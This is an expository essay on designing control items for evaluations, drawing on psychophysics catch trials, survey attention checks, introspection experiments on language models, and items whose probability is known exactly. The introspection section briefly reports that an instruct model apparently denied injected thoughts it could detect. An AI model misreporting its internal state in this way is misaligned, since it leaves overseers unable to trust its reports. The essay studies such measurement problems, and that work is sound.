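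In their simulations, assuming that there were no lapses shifted the estimated threshold by up to about 8% of the range of stimuli and understated the slope by up to 30%. Collecting more data shrank the margin of error but not the bias, so with 960 trials the true value was often outside the 95% confidence interval.

Wichmann and Hill concluded that letting the top of the curve vary essentially removes the bias. Prins reports in *The Psychometric Function and the Lapse Rate* that he couldn't reproduce this result. In his simulations, estimates of both threshold and slope were still significantly biased, especially when a procedure chose each stimulus based on earlier answers. Such procedures mostly present stimuli near the threshold, where an error is more likely to come from a weak signal than from a lapse. According to a guide to the Palamedes Toolbox, software for fitting these curves,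 data with few or no trials near the top of the curve contain almost no information about lapses.

The same is true of an evaluation in which every question is hard. Suppose a model gives 90% to events that happen 90% of the time, so its expected Brier score is 0.09. If the grading software misreads one answer in twenty as 10%, the expected score rises to about 0.12. With only the forecasting questions, an evaluator could easily mistake this for slightly worse judgment. The misreading would be obvious on the question about black pens, where any answer far from 100% is an error.

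#### Lapses in children

Researchers who test children worry about lapses most. Witton, Talcott and Henning (2017), in *Psychophysical measurements in children*, cite their own study of 350 schoolchildren, who failed 19% of the easy catch trials on average. In trained adults, lapse rates rarely reach 5%. Witton and colleagues also simulated an observer with a true threshold of 10. With a common short procedure, the average estimate was 14.1 if the observer never lapsed, 15.3 with lapses on 5% of trials, and 16.5 with lapses on 10%. Two groups of children with equal hearing could therefore seem to differ only because one group was less attentive.

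In *Psychophysics with children*, Manning, Jones and colleagues (2018) used catch trials to check how much of the difference between age groups could be due to inattention. Children aged 6 to 9 and adults saw two sets of moving dots and chose the faster one. The slower set always moved at 1.5 degrees of visual angle per second. On 16 catch trials in each session, the faster set moved at 8 degrees per second. Guesses are right half the time, so Manning and colleagues doubled the error rate on these trials to estimate the lapse rate.

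The youngest children made the most errors on catch trials and also had the highest thresholds, about 0.8 degrees per second above those of adults. But in simulations, guessing on a quarter of all trials raised the fitted threshold by only 0.18 to 0.26 degrees per second. Inattention could account for some of the difference between the age groups but probably not all of it. If a model fails some easy controls, an evaluator could estimate in the same way how much of its poor score on the main items those failures would explain.

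Errors on easy trials don't always come from lapses. Manning and colleagues mention that a child might have forgotten how to respond or lost interest in the whole task. Every participant had already got four easy practice trials right in a row, so they had probably at least understood the instructions. A few practice items with feedback could serve the same purpose for a model, as long as they're left out of the score.

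### How many controls to include

A perfect record on a few controls is weak evidence. If the true failure rate is $r$, the chance of passing $n$ independent controls is $(1-r)^n$. One common convention takes the highest plausible failure rate to be the one at which a perfect record would have a 5% chance:

$$r = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

For more than about 20 controls, this is close to $3/n$.

| Controls, all passed | Highest plausible failure rate | Chance of a perfect record if the true failure rate is 5% |
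|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 60% |
| 20 | 14% | 36% |
| 50 | 6% | 8% |
| 100 | 3% | 0.6% |
| 300 | 1% | Almost zero |

Twenty catch trials without a false alarm are compatible with a false-alarm rate of nearly 14%. Twenty trials are enough to detect a garbled output format that affects a third of the answers, but more than a third of the time they would miss a fault that affects one answer in twenty.

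An evaluation needs even more controls if each has only two options, because a guess can be right. A child who answered all 16 of Manning and colleagues' catch trials correctly in one session could still have had an error rate of 17%, which means guessing on 34% of trials. Each error in the 16 trials raised the estimated lapse rate by 12.5 percentage points. Manning and colleagues kept the number low because longer sessions would have tired the children. Asking for a probability avoids lucky guesses, because a model that isn't reading the question is unlikely to answer exactly 30% for a bag with 30 red balls out of 100.

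The number of controls needed depends on the size of the effect that the evaluator wants to rule out. If one model's accuracy on the main items is 20 points below another's, a failure rate of 3% can't explain much of the difference, so 100 controls with no failures are plenty. They aren't enough if the difference is two points. Five failures in 100 are also compatible with a wide range of true rates, from about 2% to 11%.

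Having no false alarms also makes $d'$ infinite, because $z(0)$ is minus infinity. The usual remedy is to add 0.5 to the number of false alarms and 1 to the number of no-signal trials, and to do the same for hits and signal trials. Zero false alarms in 20 no-signal trials then becomes a rate of 2.4%, and zero in 100 becomes 0.5%. With a hit rate of 80%, $d'$ would be about 2.8 with 20 no-signal trials and 3.4 with 100, even though the observer made no false alarms in either test. When false alarms are this rare, $d'$ values are comparable only between tests with the same number of no-signal trials.

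### Where to put them, and how common to make them

Manning and colleagues put their catch trials at random positions so that participants couldn't anticipate them. If every tenth trial were a catch trial, an observer could learn to pay attention only on those trials. Strict balancing has the same weakness to a lesser degree, because if each block of ten contains exactly one control, an observer who has seen nine ordinary items in a block knows that the last one is the control.

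Catch trials should still cover the whole session, because observers' performance changes over time. *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement* attributes the decline in performance on a long monitoring task to changes in bias, lapses and guessing, with no loss of sensitivity. Catch trials placed only in the first few minutes would miss most of these changes. Witton and colleagues add that an easy trial among hard ones can attract attention, in which case it underestimates how often the observer lapses on the hard trials.

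The share of no-signal trials also matters, because it changes how people respond to the other trials. In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people search images for a target. People missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when fewer than 1% did. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect.

One reason is that people who rarely find anything stop searching sooner. They also need stronger evidence to say yes, so they make fewer false alarms but also fewer hits. The effect occurs in professional work too. When researchers slipped positive cases into the normal work of a breast-cancer screening center, where cancers are rare, the staff missed them more than twice as often as when the same cases appeared in a test where cancers were common. Telling people how likely a target is doesn't get rid of the effect.

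Adding many no-signal items can therefore change the hit rate, at least in people. A model that reviews programs may also find fewer bugs when bugs are rare in the material it has already seen. The simplest precaution is to give every model the same proportion of controls and to report that proportion. If the evaluation is meant to predict performance where bugs are rare, a test in which half the programs have a bug may overstate the share of bugs the model would find.

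### No-signal trials for language models

Some of the most careful use of no-signal trials in AI comes from research on introspection, meaning a model's ability to report on its own internal state. A model can easily claim to notice something inside itself because it was trained on many people's accounts of doing so. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested such claims by adding a pattern to the model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text. He got the pattern for a word by recording the activations after a request to talk about that word and subtracting the average for other words. He then told the model that he might inject a thought, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about.

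At the best setting, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the injected concept on about 20% of trials. Interpreting that rate requires comparing it with the false-alarm rate on trials in which Lindsey injected nothing. The ordinary production models made no false alarms in 100 such trials. With that result, the highest plausible false-alarm rate is 3%, which is still far below 20%.

Lindsey scored each model by its hit rate minus its false-alarm rate. This score is simple, but it would give the cautious observer 0.60 and the eager one 0.45, although they are almost equally sensitive. The choice of score hardly matters when false alarms are near zero, as they were for Opus 4.1. It matters more for the versions of the models that Anthropic had trained not to refuse requests, some of which often claimed to detect a thought when there was none.

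False alarms also depended on how the question was worded. When Lindsey simply asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, it said yes 20% of the time without an injection. The rate rose to 42% with an injection, but only 2 of those 50 answers showed signs of real detection. A false-alarm rate therefore applies to a model with a particular prompt, so an evaluator who rewrites the prompt has to measure it again.

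Lindsey added another control to test whether an injection makes a model more likely to say yes to any question. He injected the same patterns while asking unrelated questions to which the model normally answers no. The model didn't say yes more often. Trials with no injection couldn't have ruled this out, because the suspected cause was the injection itself.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness (2026)* describes similar experiments on open models, including three versions of Google's Gemma3-27B. The base version was trained only to predict text, and the instruct version was trained further as an assistant. In the third version, the researchers had removed the internal direction linked to refusing requests.

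| Version of Gemma3-27B | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | About 40% | 42.3% | About −2 points |
| Instruct | 10.8% | 0% | 10.8 points |
| Instruct, refusal removed | 63.8% | 7.3% | 56.5 points |

The base version's hit rate was almost four times the instruct version's, but it claimed to detect a thought just as often when there was none, so its answers contained no information about the injections. Removing refusal raised the hit rate much more than the false-alarm rate, which suggests that the instruct version had been denying injections it could detect. A model's bias toward reporting or denying injections can therefore make its hit rate too high or too low.

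The researchers also varied the injection rate stated in the prompt. One prompt gave the true rate of 50%, while another claimed 20% and asked the model to be conservative. Gemma3-27B and the larger Qwen3-235B gave no false alarms with either prompt and still detected some of the injections. This is a little reassuring about stated prevalence, but it doesn't test the prevalence effect seen in people, which comes mostly from experience with earlier trials.

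#### Ordinary letters in a memory test

Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBattery*, gave 54 open-weight models text versions of 13 psychological tasks and compared the results with published human data. One was the 2-back task, in which the model reads letters one at a time and must say whether each matches the letter two places earlier. After G and V, a second G is a match. Letters that don't match are the no-signal trials, and some of these are lures, designed to be confusing.

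Like people, the models said "match" more often to lures than to ordinary letters. But they also made false alarms on 32.8% of the ordinary letters, compared with 7.1% for people, and their responses to real matches and to lures differed by only about 5 percentage points, compared with 37 for people. This happened even though the earlier letters were still in the prompt, so the models didn't have to remember them. Researchers who compared only lures with ordinary letters might have concluded that the models make humanlike mistakes.

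Performing better than chance is a weak requirement for a control. Hou and colleagues looked separately at the 32 models whose hit rate was significantly above their false-alarm rate. These models still had a false-alarm rate about 27 percentage points higher than people's, and most were barely better than guessing. Only three reached 80% accuracy with matches and non-matches weighted equally, and all three reasoned at length before answering.

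High false-alarm rates weren't a general trait of the models, either. In another task, the model had to press for one color and hold back for the other. None of the nine models with at least 27 billion parameters pressed when it should have held back, while people did so 21% of the time. On the 2-back task, the same nine models had a false-alarm rate that averaged 35 percentage points higher than people's. Passing a control on one task is poor evidence about performance on another, so a control should require the model to do something similar to the main items.

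Hou and colleagues also found a bias that swapping labels can reveal. In a betting task, the models classified strings of letters and then wagered one or two sweets on each answer. Thirty-seven of the 54 models always made the same wager, including some that classified accurately. The researchers then offered the wagers as options A and B and swapped the labels. Of the 51 models they retested, 30 chose the same letter at least 90% of the time, which suggests that the apparently constant confidence was mostly a preference for a label. An evaluator can guard against this by making "yes" the right answer to half the controls and by swapping the order of the options.

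No humans took the text versions of these tasks, so some of the differences may come from the adaptation. Hou and colleagues also tested mostly small models and no closed ones.

### Easy questions that models get wrong

Evaluators can find easy controls by collecting questions that people find easy but that some model has already got wrong. Suppose a new model answers 97% of the questions on such a test correctly.

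The other 3% can't be used as a lapse rate for the easy items of another test, because a test built from known failures probably contains far more trouble spots than a random collection of easy questions would. Such a test is good at showing where models still fail. A psychologist who picked catch trials that earlier participants had failed would overestimate lapses in the same way.

It also helps to ask each question several times and count it as passed only if every answer is right. If a model had a 97% chance of answering correctly on each try and its errors were independent, it would pass about 86% of questions asked five times. If it instead always failed the same 3% of questions, it would still pass 97%, however many times each was asked. Repeating a failed control can therefore help distinguish an occasional error from a question the model consistently misreads.

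### Separate calls and shared contexts

The comparison with human observers only partly holds when an evaluator asks each question in a separate call. The model sees only that question, so it can't get tired, learn how common the controls are, or anticipate the next one, and the order of the questions doesn't affect its answers. It still makes sense to spread the controls over the whole run, because the surrounding software can change. For instance, a server might start cutting off long replies halfway through the run, and controls placed only at the beginning wouldn't reveal the problem.

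A person who misses an obvious signal will probably catch it next time, while a model may give the same wrong answer every time it gets the same prompt. Hou and colleagues ran 51 of their models a second time with random sampling turned off, and more than 95% of the responses were the same. Asking one coin question 100 times in this way is much closer to using one control than 100. The figures for perfect records in the table above assume independent trials, so an evaluator needs many different questions. Even then, the result applies only to the kind of question sampled, so 100 correct answers about coins and dice don't rule out errors on long news stories.

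When many questions share one context, the model can see the earlier questions and its own answers, as it could in the 2-back task, so expectation, habit and copying can again affect its answers. For example, after answering 50% to five coin questions, a model might drift towards 50% on the interest-rate question that follows. Placing controls at random and keeping their share modest matter here for the same reasons as with people. The evaluator can check for interference by running the main items with and without the controls and comparing the answers.

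## Deciding what to do when a control is failed: attention checks in surveys

Any evaluation with enough controls will produce some wrong answers to them, and the evaluator must then decide what to do with the rest of the results. Survey researchers have argued over the same decision for years. Many of their questionnaires contain attention checks, items that anyone who reads them should answer in one particular way, and researchers usually remove respondents who answer wrongly from the data. Lundmark, Krosnick and colleagues (2025), in *Do Attention Checks Work in Removing Thoughtless Responding?*, found that researchers had used attention checks to exclude respondents in 42% of the 139 articles that the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology* published in 2019.

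Excluding respondents who fail an attention check can save an experiment that careless answers would otherwise have ruined. It can also produce a spurious effect, and it is much less suitable for language models than for people.

### Kinds of attention check

An instructed-response item tells respondents which option to select. In an example from Lundmark and colleagues, respondents must choose "Slightly disagree", supposedly to confirm that their computer works properly with the survey's. The Association for Psychological Science's *Student Notebook* warns that using more than one such item in every 50 can irritate respondents.

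An instructional manipulation check hides an instruction in a longer text. Oppenheimer, Meyvis and Davidenko (2009), in *Instructional manipulation checks*, introduced it with a question that seems to be about sports. The question has a paragraph of text above a list of sports to tick, but the paragraph instructs respondents to ignore the list and click on the title instead. Someone who skims will tick a few sports and fail.

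Bogus items, also called infrequency items, have an answer obvious from ordinary knowledge. Hauser, Sunderrajan and colleagues (2016), in *Prior Exposure to Instructional Manipulation Checks does not Attenuate Survey Context Effects*, quote the question "While watching television, have you ever had a fatal heart attack?" Anyone who answers anything but "never" presumably hasn't read the question. But a respondent who ticks "never" all the way down the page will pass. Meade and Craig (2012) found both random and nonrandom patterns of careless answering, and concluded that researchers need different measures to detect each. They classified about 10% to 12% of undergraduates taking a long survey as careless.

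Researchers who use a vignette (a short invented story) often check whether people took it in. In 2013, Press, Sagan and Valentino gave Americans an article about a possible strike on a terrorist weapons lab. They then asked whether the article had described nuclear weapons as just as effective as conventional ones, moderately more effective or much more effective. A wrong answer may come from inattention or from a different idea of what "moderately" means.

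Each of these checks has a counterpart for models. An instruction to answer 30% tests little beyond whether the software reads the answer correctly, since AI agents can already pass the attention checks in online surveys. The question about the box of black pens resembles a bogus item. The counterpart of the sports question is a forecasting question with a sentence in the middle saying that a coin toss will decide the outcome. After a long business problem, the evaluator can also ask the model to repeat the stated base rate, which helps distinguish a misreading from a mistake in the calculation.

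### How often people fail

| Check | Respondents | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Sports question on paper | 336 students considering a psychology major or minor | 17.5% |
| Sports question on paper | 87 students not considering one | 28.7% |
| Sports question on paper, supervised | 57 students not considering one | 14.0% |
| Sports question on screen, end of study | 213 people at New York University | 46% |
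| Sports question on screen, start of study | 144 people at New York University | 35% |
| Instruction to click a blue dot | Over 1,000 undergraduates | About 7% |
| Version of the sports question | About 800 online workers | 6.5% |

The first six rows are from Oppenheimer and colleagues, and the last is from Hauser and colleagues, who recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Workers there need good ratings to get future work, which may explain why so few of them failed. At the other extreme, *Attention by design* (2017) reports that attention checks removed more than 70% of some samples.

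Failure rates vary widely for much the same question, so they depend on the check and the circumstances as well as on the respondents. The blue-dot instruction was short and had no decoy question, and far fewer people missed it. Oppenheimer and colleagues advise making a check resemble the rest of the survey, because it is useful only if people who fail it also skip other instructions. Similarly, a model may fail an unusually tricky control and still read the main items well.

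### What exclusion gains

Oppenheimer and colleagues tried exclusion on an experiment whose result was already well known. They asked people to imagine sitting on a hot beach while a friend offers to fetch a soda, and to name the most they would pay for it. The soda came from a run-down grocery store in one version and a fancy resort in the other. In the original experiment, which was about beer, people offered more when the drink came from the resort. Oppenheimer and colleagues found this effect only after they removed the 46% of participants who had failed the sports question.

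| Respondents | Grocery store | Resort | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed (115) | $2.05 | $3.04 | $0.99 |
| Failed (98) | $3.05 | $2.43 | −$0.62 |

Removing people who fail the check can raise statistical power, the chance of detecting an effect that exists, for two reasons. People who ignore the story dilute the average difference. If 46% of the sample is unaffected, a difference of $0.99 among the others shrinks to about $0.53 overall. Careless answers also vary more. Here the variance was 26.4 among those who failed and 3.5 among those who passed. These figures give a standard error for the difference of about $0.51 for the whole sample and $0.35 for those who passed, even though the second group was only about half as large.

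The gain is smaller when few people fail. Suppose a share $f$ of respondents ignores the treatment (the part of the study that the researcher varies), and their answers are no more scattered than anyone else's. Removing them multiplies the ratio of the effect to its standard error by

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-f}}.$$

That is a gain of 36% when 46% of people fail, but less than 4% when 7% do. If the people who failed were affected like everyone else, removing them multiplies the ratio by $\sqrt{1-f}$ instead, and the study loses power.

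Researchers therefore need to know whether people who fail a check really ignore the treatment. The soda prices alone don't settle this, because the two groups' reactions didn't differ significantly. Oppenheimer and colleagues got better evidence from a second experiment, in which they moved the check to the beginning and made anyone who failed try again until they passed. Of the 50 people who failed, 35 passed on the second attempt and one needed five attempts. Afterwards these 50 offered $3.23 for the resort's soda and $2.13 for the grocery store's, much like the people who had passed immediately ($2.96 and $2.02). Those who failed at first apparently hadn't been reading, and responded like the others once they did.

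Oppenheimer and colleagues recommend this approach over exclusion where possible, because it reduces noise and keeps the whole sample. In *Attention! Do We Really Need Attention Checks?* (2024), three earlier laboratory findings replicated among attentive participants but not among inattentive ones, which also supports the idea that inattention hides effects.

### The cost of strict rules

Suppose a careful respondent fails any one check 5% of the time, through a slip or a misunderstanding. If a survey has three checks and the researcher removes anyone who fails even one, the chance of wrongly excluding a careful respondent is

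$$1 - 0.95^3 \approx 0.143.$$

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 respondents are careless, which is close to Meade and Craig's estimate. Suppose also that careless respondents fail each check 60% of the time and that failures are independent.

| Rule for exclusion | Careful people excluded (of 900) | Careless people excluded (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Fails the only check | 45 | 60 |
| Fails at least one of three | 128 | 94 |
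| Fails at least two of three | 7 | 65 |
| Fails all three | 0 | 22 |

The strictest rule catches nearly all the careless respondents, but most of the people it excludes are careful. Requiring two failures misses about a third of the careless respondents and keeps nearly all the careful ones. The 60% is only an assumption, but careful people will usually outnumber careless ones, so even a low rate of slips among them can mean that many careful people fail a check.

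An evaluation of a model may have many more controls. If a model fails each of 100 controls 1% of the time, it has a 63% chance of at least one failure, so a rule that allows no failures would reject most models this reliable. If the evaluator acts only on five or more failures, this model would trigger the rule in about one in 300 evaluations, while a model that fails each control 10% of the time would trigger it in about 98% of them. These calculations again assume independent failures, so the evaluator should also look at how many different kinds of control the model failed.

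### Who is left after exclusion

Even when a check correctly identifies inattentive people, removing everyone who fails can leave a sample that no longer represents the public. In 2014, Berinsky, Margolis and Sances found that passing attention checks was related to age, education and other traits that matter in political surveys. Oppenheimer and colleagues found no relation with age or gender, but their respondents were mostly students, who differ little in age or education.

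Removing participants who fail an attention check can cause a more serious problem in experiments. Random assignment makes the groups comparable at the start, but if the treatment affects who passes the check, the groups may no longer be comparable after the removal. *To be or not to be in the sample?*, a paper on accounting research, describes a dispute between those who recommend removing participants to gain statistical power and those who warn that removal endangers the randomization.

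Aronow, Baron and Pinson (2019) prove in *A Note on Dropping Experimental Subjects who Fail a Manipulation Check* that this can happen even when the same share fails in every group. Their example, applied here to a survey with two versions of a news article, has three equally common types of people.

| Type (one third each) | Approves of the policy | Passes after version 1 | Passes after version 2 |
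|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No | Yes |
| B | No | Yes | No |
| C | No | Yes | Yes |

Nobody's opinion depends on the article. With everyone included, approval is one third in both groups, which correctly shows no effect. One third of each group fails the check, and these equal failure rates look reassuring. But after exclusion, the first group consists of types B and C, with 0% approval, and the second consists of types A and C, with 50% approval. The researcher would report an effect of 50 percentage points that is due entirely to the exclusions.

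Aronow and colleagues found a real case of this problem when they repeated the survey on nuclear weapons with 2,733 people and kept everyone's answers. The article gave nuclear weapons a 90% chance of success and conventional ones 90%, 70% or 45%. The original study excluded people who failed the question about the article, and reported that approval of a nuclear strike rose steadily as conventional weapons became less effective. With everyone included, approval was practically the same at 70% and 45%. Many people who failed the question in the 70% group considered the gap between 90% and 70% large. The check counted that as an error, so exclusion removed people who had read the article and reacted strongly to it.

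The 90% and 45% groups had similar failure rates, at 6.4% and 7.5%, but different kinds of people failed in each. Women made up 24.9% of those who failed in the 90% group and 63.7% in the 45% group.

A check placed before the treatment avoids this bias, because the treatment can't affect who passes. The results apply only to people who can pass the check, but the groups remain comparable. Aronow and colleagues advise researchers who have only a check placed after the treatment to analyze everyone in their originally assigned groups.

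### Checks that change later answers

Checking early has its own risk, because a trick question can put people on their guard. Hauser and Schwarz tested this in 2015 by giving people the sports question either before or after a set of problems with tempting wrong answers. For example, if 5 machines take 5 minutes to make 5 widgets, how long do 100 machines take to make 100 widgets? Many people say 100 minutes, but the answer is 5. People who saw the sports question first did better on these problems. In a second experiment, seeing it first also improved performance on probability problems.

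Hauser, Ellsworth and Gonzalez (2018), in *Are Manipulation Checks Necessary?*, point out that a check can affect participants as well as measure them. They describe an experiment in which sadness lowered people's satisfaction with life, except when the researchers had first asked how they were feeling. They also examined 204 articles with a manipulation check. In 180 of these, a verbal check always appeared at the same point, so those researchers couldn't have detected such an effect.

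Studies of ordinary survey questions have found less evidence that attention checks change people's answers. Hauser, Sunderrajan and colleagues tested whether an earlier check would weaken well-known quirks of survey answers, such as a tendency to choose the first option on a list. Nine of these quirks appeared when the check came last, and eight of them were about as strong when it came first. The ninth, in a question about the importance of television, seemed to disappear, but the evidence for this was weak (p = .075). If the check had no effect and the nine tests were independent, there would be about a 50% chance of at least one result that strong. Kung, Kwok and Brown (2018) ran two studies with 816 people in total and found no evidence that instructed-response items or an instructional manipulation check affected answers to a standard management questionnaire.

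The findings are compatible if a check mainly encourages people to look for tricks. That helps on a problem with a tempting wrong answer but makes little difference to answers about television. The main items in evaluations of AI judgment are closer to the reasoning problems. A model that has just seen an obvious trick might work more carefully on the forecasts that follow, and so score better than it would in ordinary use. Evaluators can measure that effect as Hauser and Schwarz did, by putting the control before the main items in half the runs and after them in the other half. They can also avoid it by asking each question in a separate call.

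### Acting on a model's failures

The soda experiment showed no effect with everyone included and a clear one after participants who failed the check were excluded. A researcher who chose the exclusion rule after seeing both results could have reported either. Evaluators have the same freedom when they compare models, so before they see any scores, they should write down how far an answer must be from the correct probability to count as a failure, how many failures lead to action, and what the action is.

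The response to a failed control should depend on how wrong the answer is. An answer of 49% for a fair coin is harmless for most purposes, while 70% suggests a problem. An answer of 2% for the box of black pens is so wrong that it is more likely to have been reversed or misread than poorly estimated. Berinsky, Margolis and Sances recommended using several checks and showing results at different levels of attention, instead of dividing people into those who passed and those who failed. An evaluator can likewise report main-item scores separately for runs with no failures, minor failures and severe failures.

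The pattern of failures often indicates where to look first.

| Pattern | What to inspect |
|---|---|
| An answer of 0.3 appears in the results as 0.3% | How the parser (the software that extracts answers) handles decimals |
| Certain events get about 0% | Whether the question or the answer key reverses the event |
| Every item gets 50% | Instructions that encourage caution, or a default value for missing answers |
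| Only long items go wrong | Limits on the length of the prompt or the reply |
| Coin questions are right but computed probabilities are wrong | The answer key, then the model's working |

Survey researchers also use indirect signs of inattention, such as response times. *Measuring Attentiveness in Self-Administered Surveys* (Berinsky, Frydman and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes these from direct checks such as bogus items. For a model, the length of its replies and the number of different percentages it uses can serve the same purpose, and both can be measured without collecting extra data.

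It makes sense to rule out faults in the setup before blaming the model. Survey researchers had a similar dispute after one study estimated that only 2.6% of its Mechanical Turk participants were usable. Cuskley and Sulik (2024), in *The burden for high quality online data collection lies with researchers*, replied that this figure was unusually low and that researchers, not the recruitment platform, were responsible for the quality of their data. Evaluators of AI models bear even more of that responsibility, because they can inspect the prompt, the parser and the answer key. Reading a few dozen raw replies will often reveal the fault. If several unrelated models fail the same control, the control itself is probably faulty.

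After correcting a fault, the evaluator should rerun every model on every item, since the fault may have affected the main items too. An evaluator could keep revising the prompt until a favored model passes. Limiting revisions in advance and using new controls for the final run both reduce this risk. If the inspection finds nothing wrong, the failure is the model's and should stay in the results.

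### Why dropping failed runs flatters a model

Suppose a model answers 100 equal batches of forecasting questions, each with its own control. In 90 batches it passes the control, and its average Brier score on the forecasts is 0.15. In the other ten it mixes up the questions, fails the control and averages 0.35. Its score over all the batches is

$$0.9 \times 0.15 + 0.1 \times 0.35 = 0.17.$$

If the evaluator drops the ten failures, the model scores 0.15 and beats a rival that passed every control and scored 0.16. But someone who used both models for the same work would get better forecasts from the rival.

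Survey researchers can defend excluding respondents who fail a check because they usually want to know what people think or how a treatment affects them, and an answer from someone who didn't read the question is poor evidence of either. An evaluator wants to know how well the model performs, and its tendency to mix up questions is part of that performance. The main score should therefore include the failed runs. The score without them is also worth reporting, because the difference shows how much the model might gain if that problem were fixed.

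Dropping batches with failed controls can also mean that two models are scored on different questions. One model might fail its controls mostly in batches with long documents, while another fails equally often but at random. If long documents make forecasting harder, exclusion removes hard questions for the first model and a random selection for the second. Equal failure rates would hide this difference, as they did in the survey on nuclear weapons. Comparing the models only on batches where both passed gives them the same questions, but the result may apply only to easier material. Comparing two prompts has the same problem, because the prompt is the treatment and the model answers every control after receiving it.

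Screening beforehand doesn't help much either. A person who passes a check at the start of a survey will probably stay fairly attentive for the next few questions, but a model that answers each question in a separate call carries nothing over from one call to the next. Passing a control is therefore evidence about the model and the setup in general, but not about any particular later answer.

An evaluator can rerun a batch when the failure clearly had nothing to do with the model, such as a server crash before the model replied. But rerunning a batch because the model gave a wrong answer, and keeping only the successful attempt, makes the model look more reliable than it is. A model that fails a control half the time has a 97% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. If a product runs the same check on every request and retries automatically, the evaluator can fairly include retries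 in the test, as long as the report states how many attempts the product needed and how often it still failed.

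## Writing items whose probability is really known

Blaming a model for a failed control makes sense only if the answer key is right. Many questions seem to have an obvious probability but turn out to have a different one, or none that everybody would accept. An evaluator can avoid most of these mistakes by building every item in the same way:

1. Choose a random process with known chances, ideally one that a short program can run.
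2. Compute the correct probability exactly, by counting every possible case.
3. Put everything the model may use into the prompt.
4. Ask for the answer in the same format as in the main items.
5. Have someone who hasn't seen the key solve the item from its text.
6. If the item needs an outcome, draw it after the model has answered or commit to it in advance.

### A worked example with two urns

Urn A holds 7 red and 3 blue balls, and urn B holds 3 red and 7 blue. A program picks urn A with probability 0.4 and urn B otherwise, then draws a ball at random from that urn. The ball is red. The program puts it back and draws again at random from the same urn. What is the chance that the urn is A, and what is the chance that the second ball is red?

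Picking urn A with probability 0.4 is like picking at random from five tickets, two of them marked A. Each of the two draws has ten possible balls, so there are 5 × 10 × 10 = 500 equally likely cases.

| Urn | All cases | First ball red | Both balls red |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 140 | 98 |
| B | 300 | 90 | 27 |
| Total | 500 | 230 | 125 |

Since the first ball was red, only 230 cases remain. The urn is A in 140 of them, a probability of 0.609, and the next ball is red in 125, a probability of 0.543.

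It is worth working out the answers that common mistakes would give.

| Mistake | Chance that the urn is A | Chance that the next ball is red |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.9% | 54.3% |
| Ignoring the red ball | 40% | 46% |
| Treating the urns as equally likely at first | 70% | 58% |
| Treating urn A as certain after the red ball | 100% | 70% |
| Forgetting that the ball goes back | 60.9% | 49.3% |

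An evaluator who accepted any answer within five percentage points of the correct one would pass a model that answered 58% for the next ball, even though it ignored the 0.4. The last row also shows that leaving out one phrase, the one specifying whether the ball is put back, makes both 54.3% and 49.3% defensible.

A simulation can check the counting. The evaluator runs the process a million times and discards the runs that begin with a blue ball. About 460,000 runs remain, and the share with a second red ball should be within about 0.15 percentage points of the key. Potash (2026) checked computed answers this way in *Latent Coherence*. But if the same person writes the item and the simulation, both can contain the same misunderstanding, so someone else should still solve the item from its text.

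The parser needs checking too. A model that explains its work on the urn item may mention 0.4, 0.7 and 0.609 before it gets to 0.543. If the parser takes the first number, the evaluator will think the model ignored the red ball. When Potash reparsed all the replies with better rules, 125 of one model's recorded answers changed.

### Drawing the outcome

Only items that ask the model to predict a result, such as the coin flips that test for leakage, need an actual outcome. It is safest to draw the outcome after saving the model's answers, because a result that doesn't exist yet can't leak. If an AI wrote the program that makes the draws, somebody should check that it doesn't fix the random seed, because a fixed seed would produce the same results in every run. Gu and colleagues describe fixing the seed as common practice in generated code.

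A public source of random numbers lets outsiders check the draw. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) says its randomness beacon posts 512 random bits every 60 seconds, with each block numbered, time-stamped and signed. An evaluator could announce that the first 40 bits of the noon block will decide 40 coin flips, and collect all the answers before noon. One aim given in NIST's *Interoperable Randomness Beacons* is to prevent auditors from biasing a selection or being accused of doing so.

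Sometimes the results have to exist before the models make their calls, for example because several models will call the same flips on different days. The evaluator can then publish a cryptographic hash of the results, a short fingerprint that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. This is called a commitment scheme, and *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) lists two requirements for it. The published value must reveal nothing about the results (hiding), and it must be impossible to match that value to different results later (binding).

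A plain hash of 40 flips doesn't hide them, because a computer could hash all of the roughly 1.1 trillion possible sequences and find the match. The evaluator should add a long random string to the flips before hashing them, then publish the string and the flips after the test. *Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (2026) proposes a similar procedure for language-model benchmarks, with the commitments stored on a blockchain. For a few dozen controls, a dated public post would probably be enough.

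A commitment proves that the evaluator didn't change the results, but not that the results were random, since the evaluator could have committed to 40 heads. To rule this out, the evaluator can commit to a secret string of 40 bits, wait for the next beacon block, and flip each secret bit where the block has a 1. Then neither the evaluator nor the beacon's operator can choose the results, which stay secret until the evaluator reveals the string.

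### The same item in disguise

The urn question can be rewritten as a disguised control about two suppliers.

> A shop buys light bulbs in crates of 200 from two suppliers, Brenlow and Ostrick. Each pallet holds crates from one supplier. In the storeroom, 40% of the pallets are from Brenlow and 60% are from Ostrick. Treat the rates in the shop's defect records as exact: 70% of Brenlow's crates and 30% of Ostrick's contain at least one faulty bulb, independently of the other crates. The manager picks a pallet from the storeroom at random. Its label is missing, which happens equally often with both suppliers. The first crate she opens contains a faulty bulb. What is the probability that the next crate from this pallet also contains one?

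The answer is again 54.3%, but the question is harder. The model has to treat the pallet as the urn and the independence of the crates as putting the ball back, and it has to ignore the number of bulbs in a crate. It also has to disregard the fact that in real factories, one faulty crate often means that others from the same production run are faulty. An error could come from any of these steps or from the arithmetic. If the model also answers the urn version correctly, arithmetic is the least likely cause.

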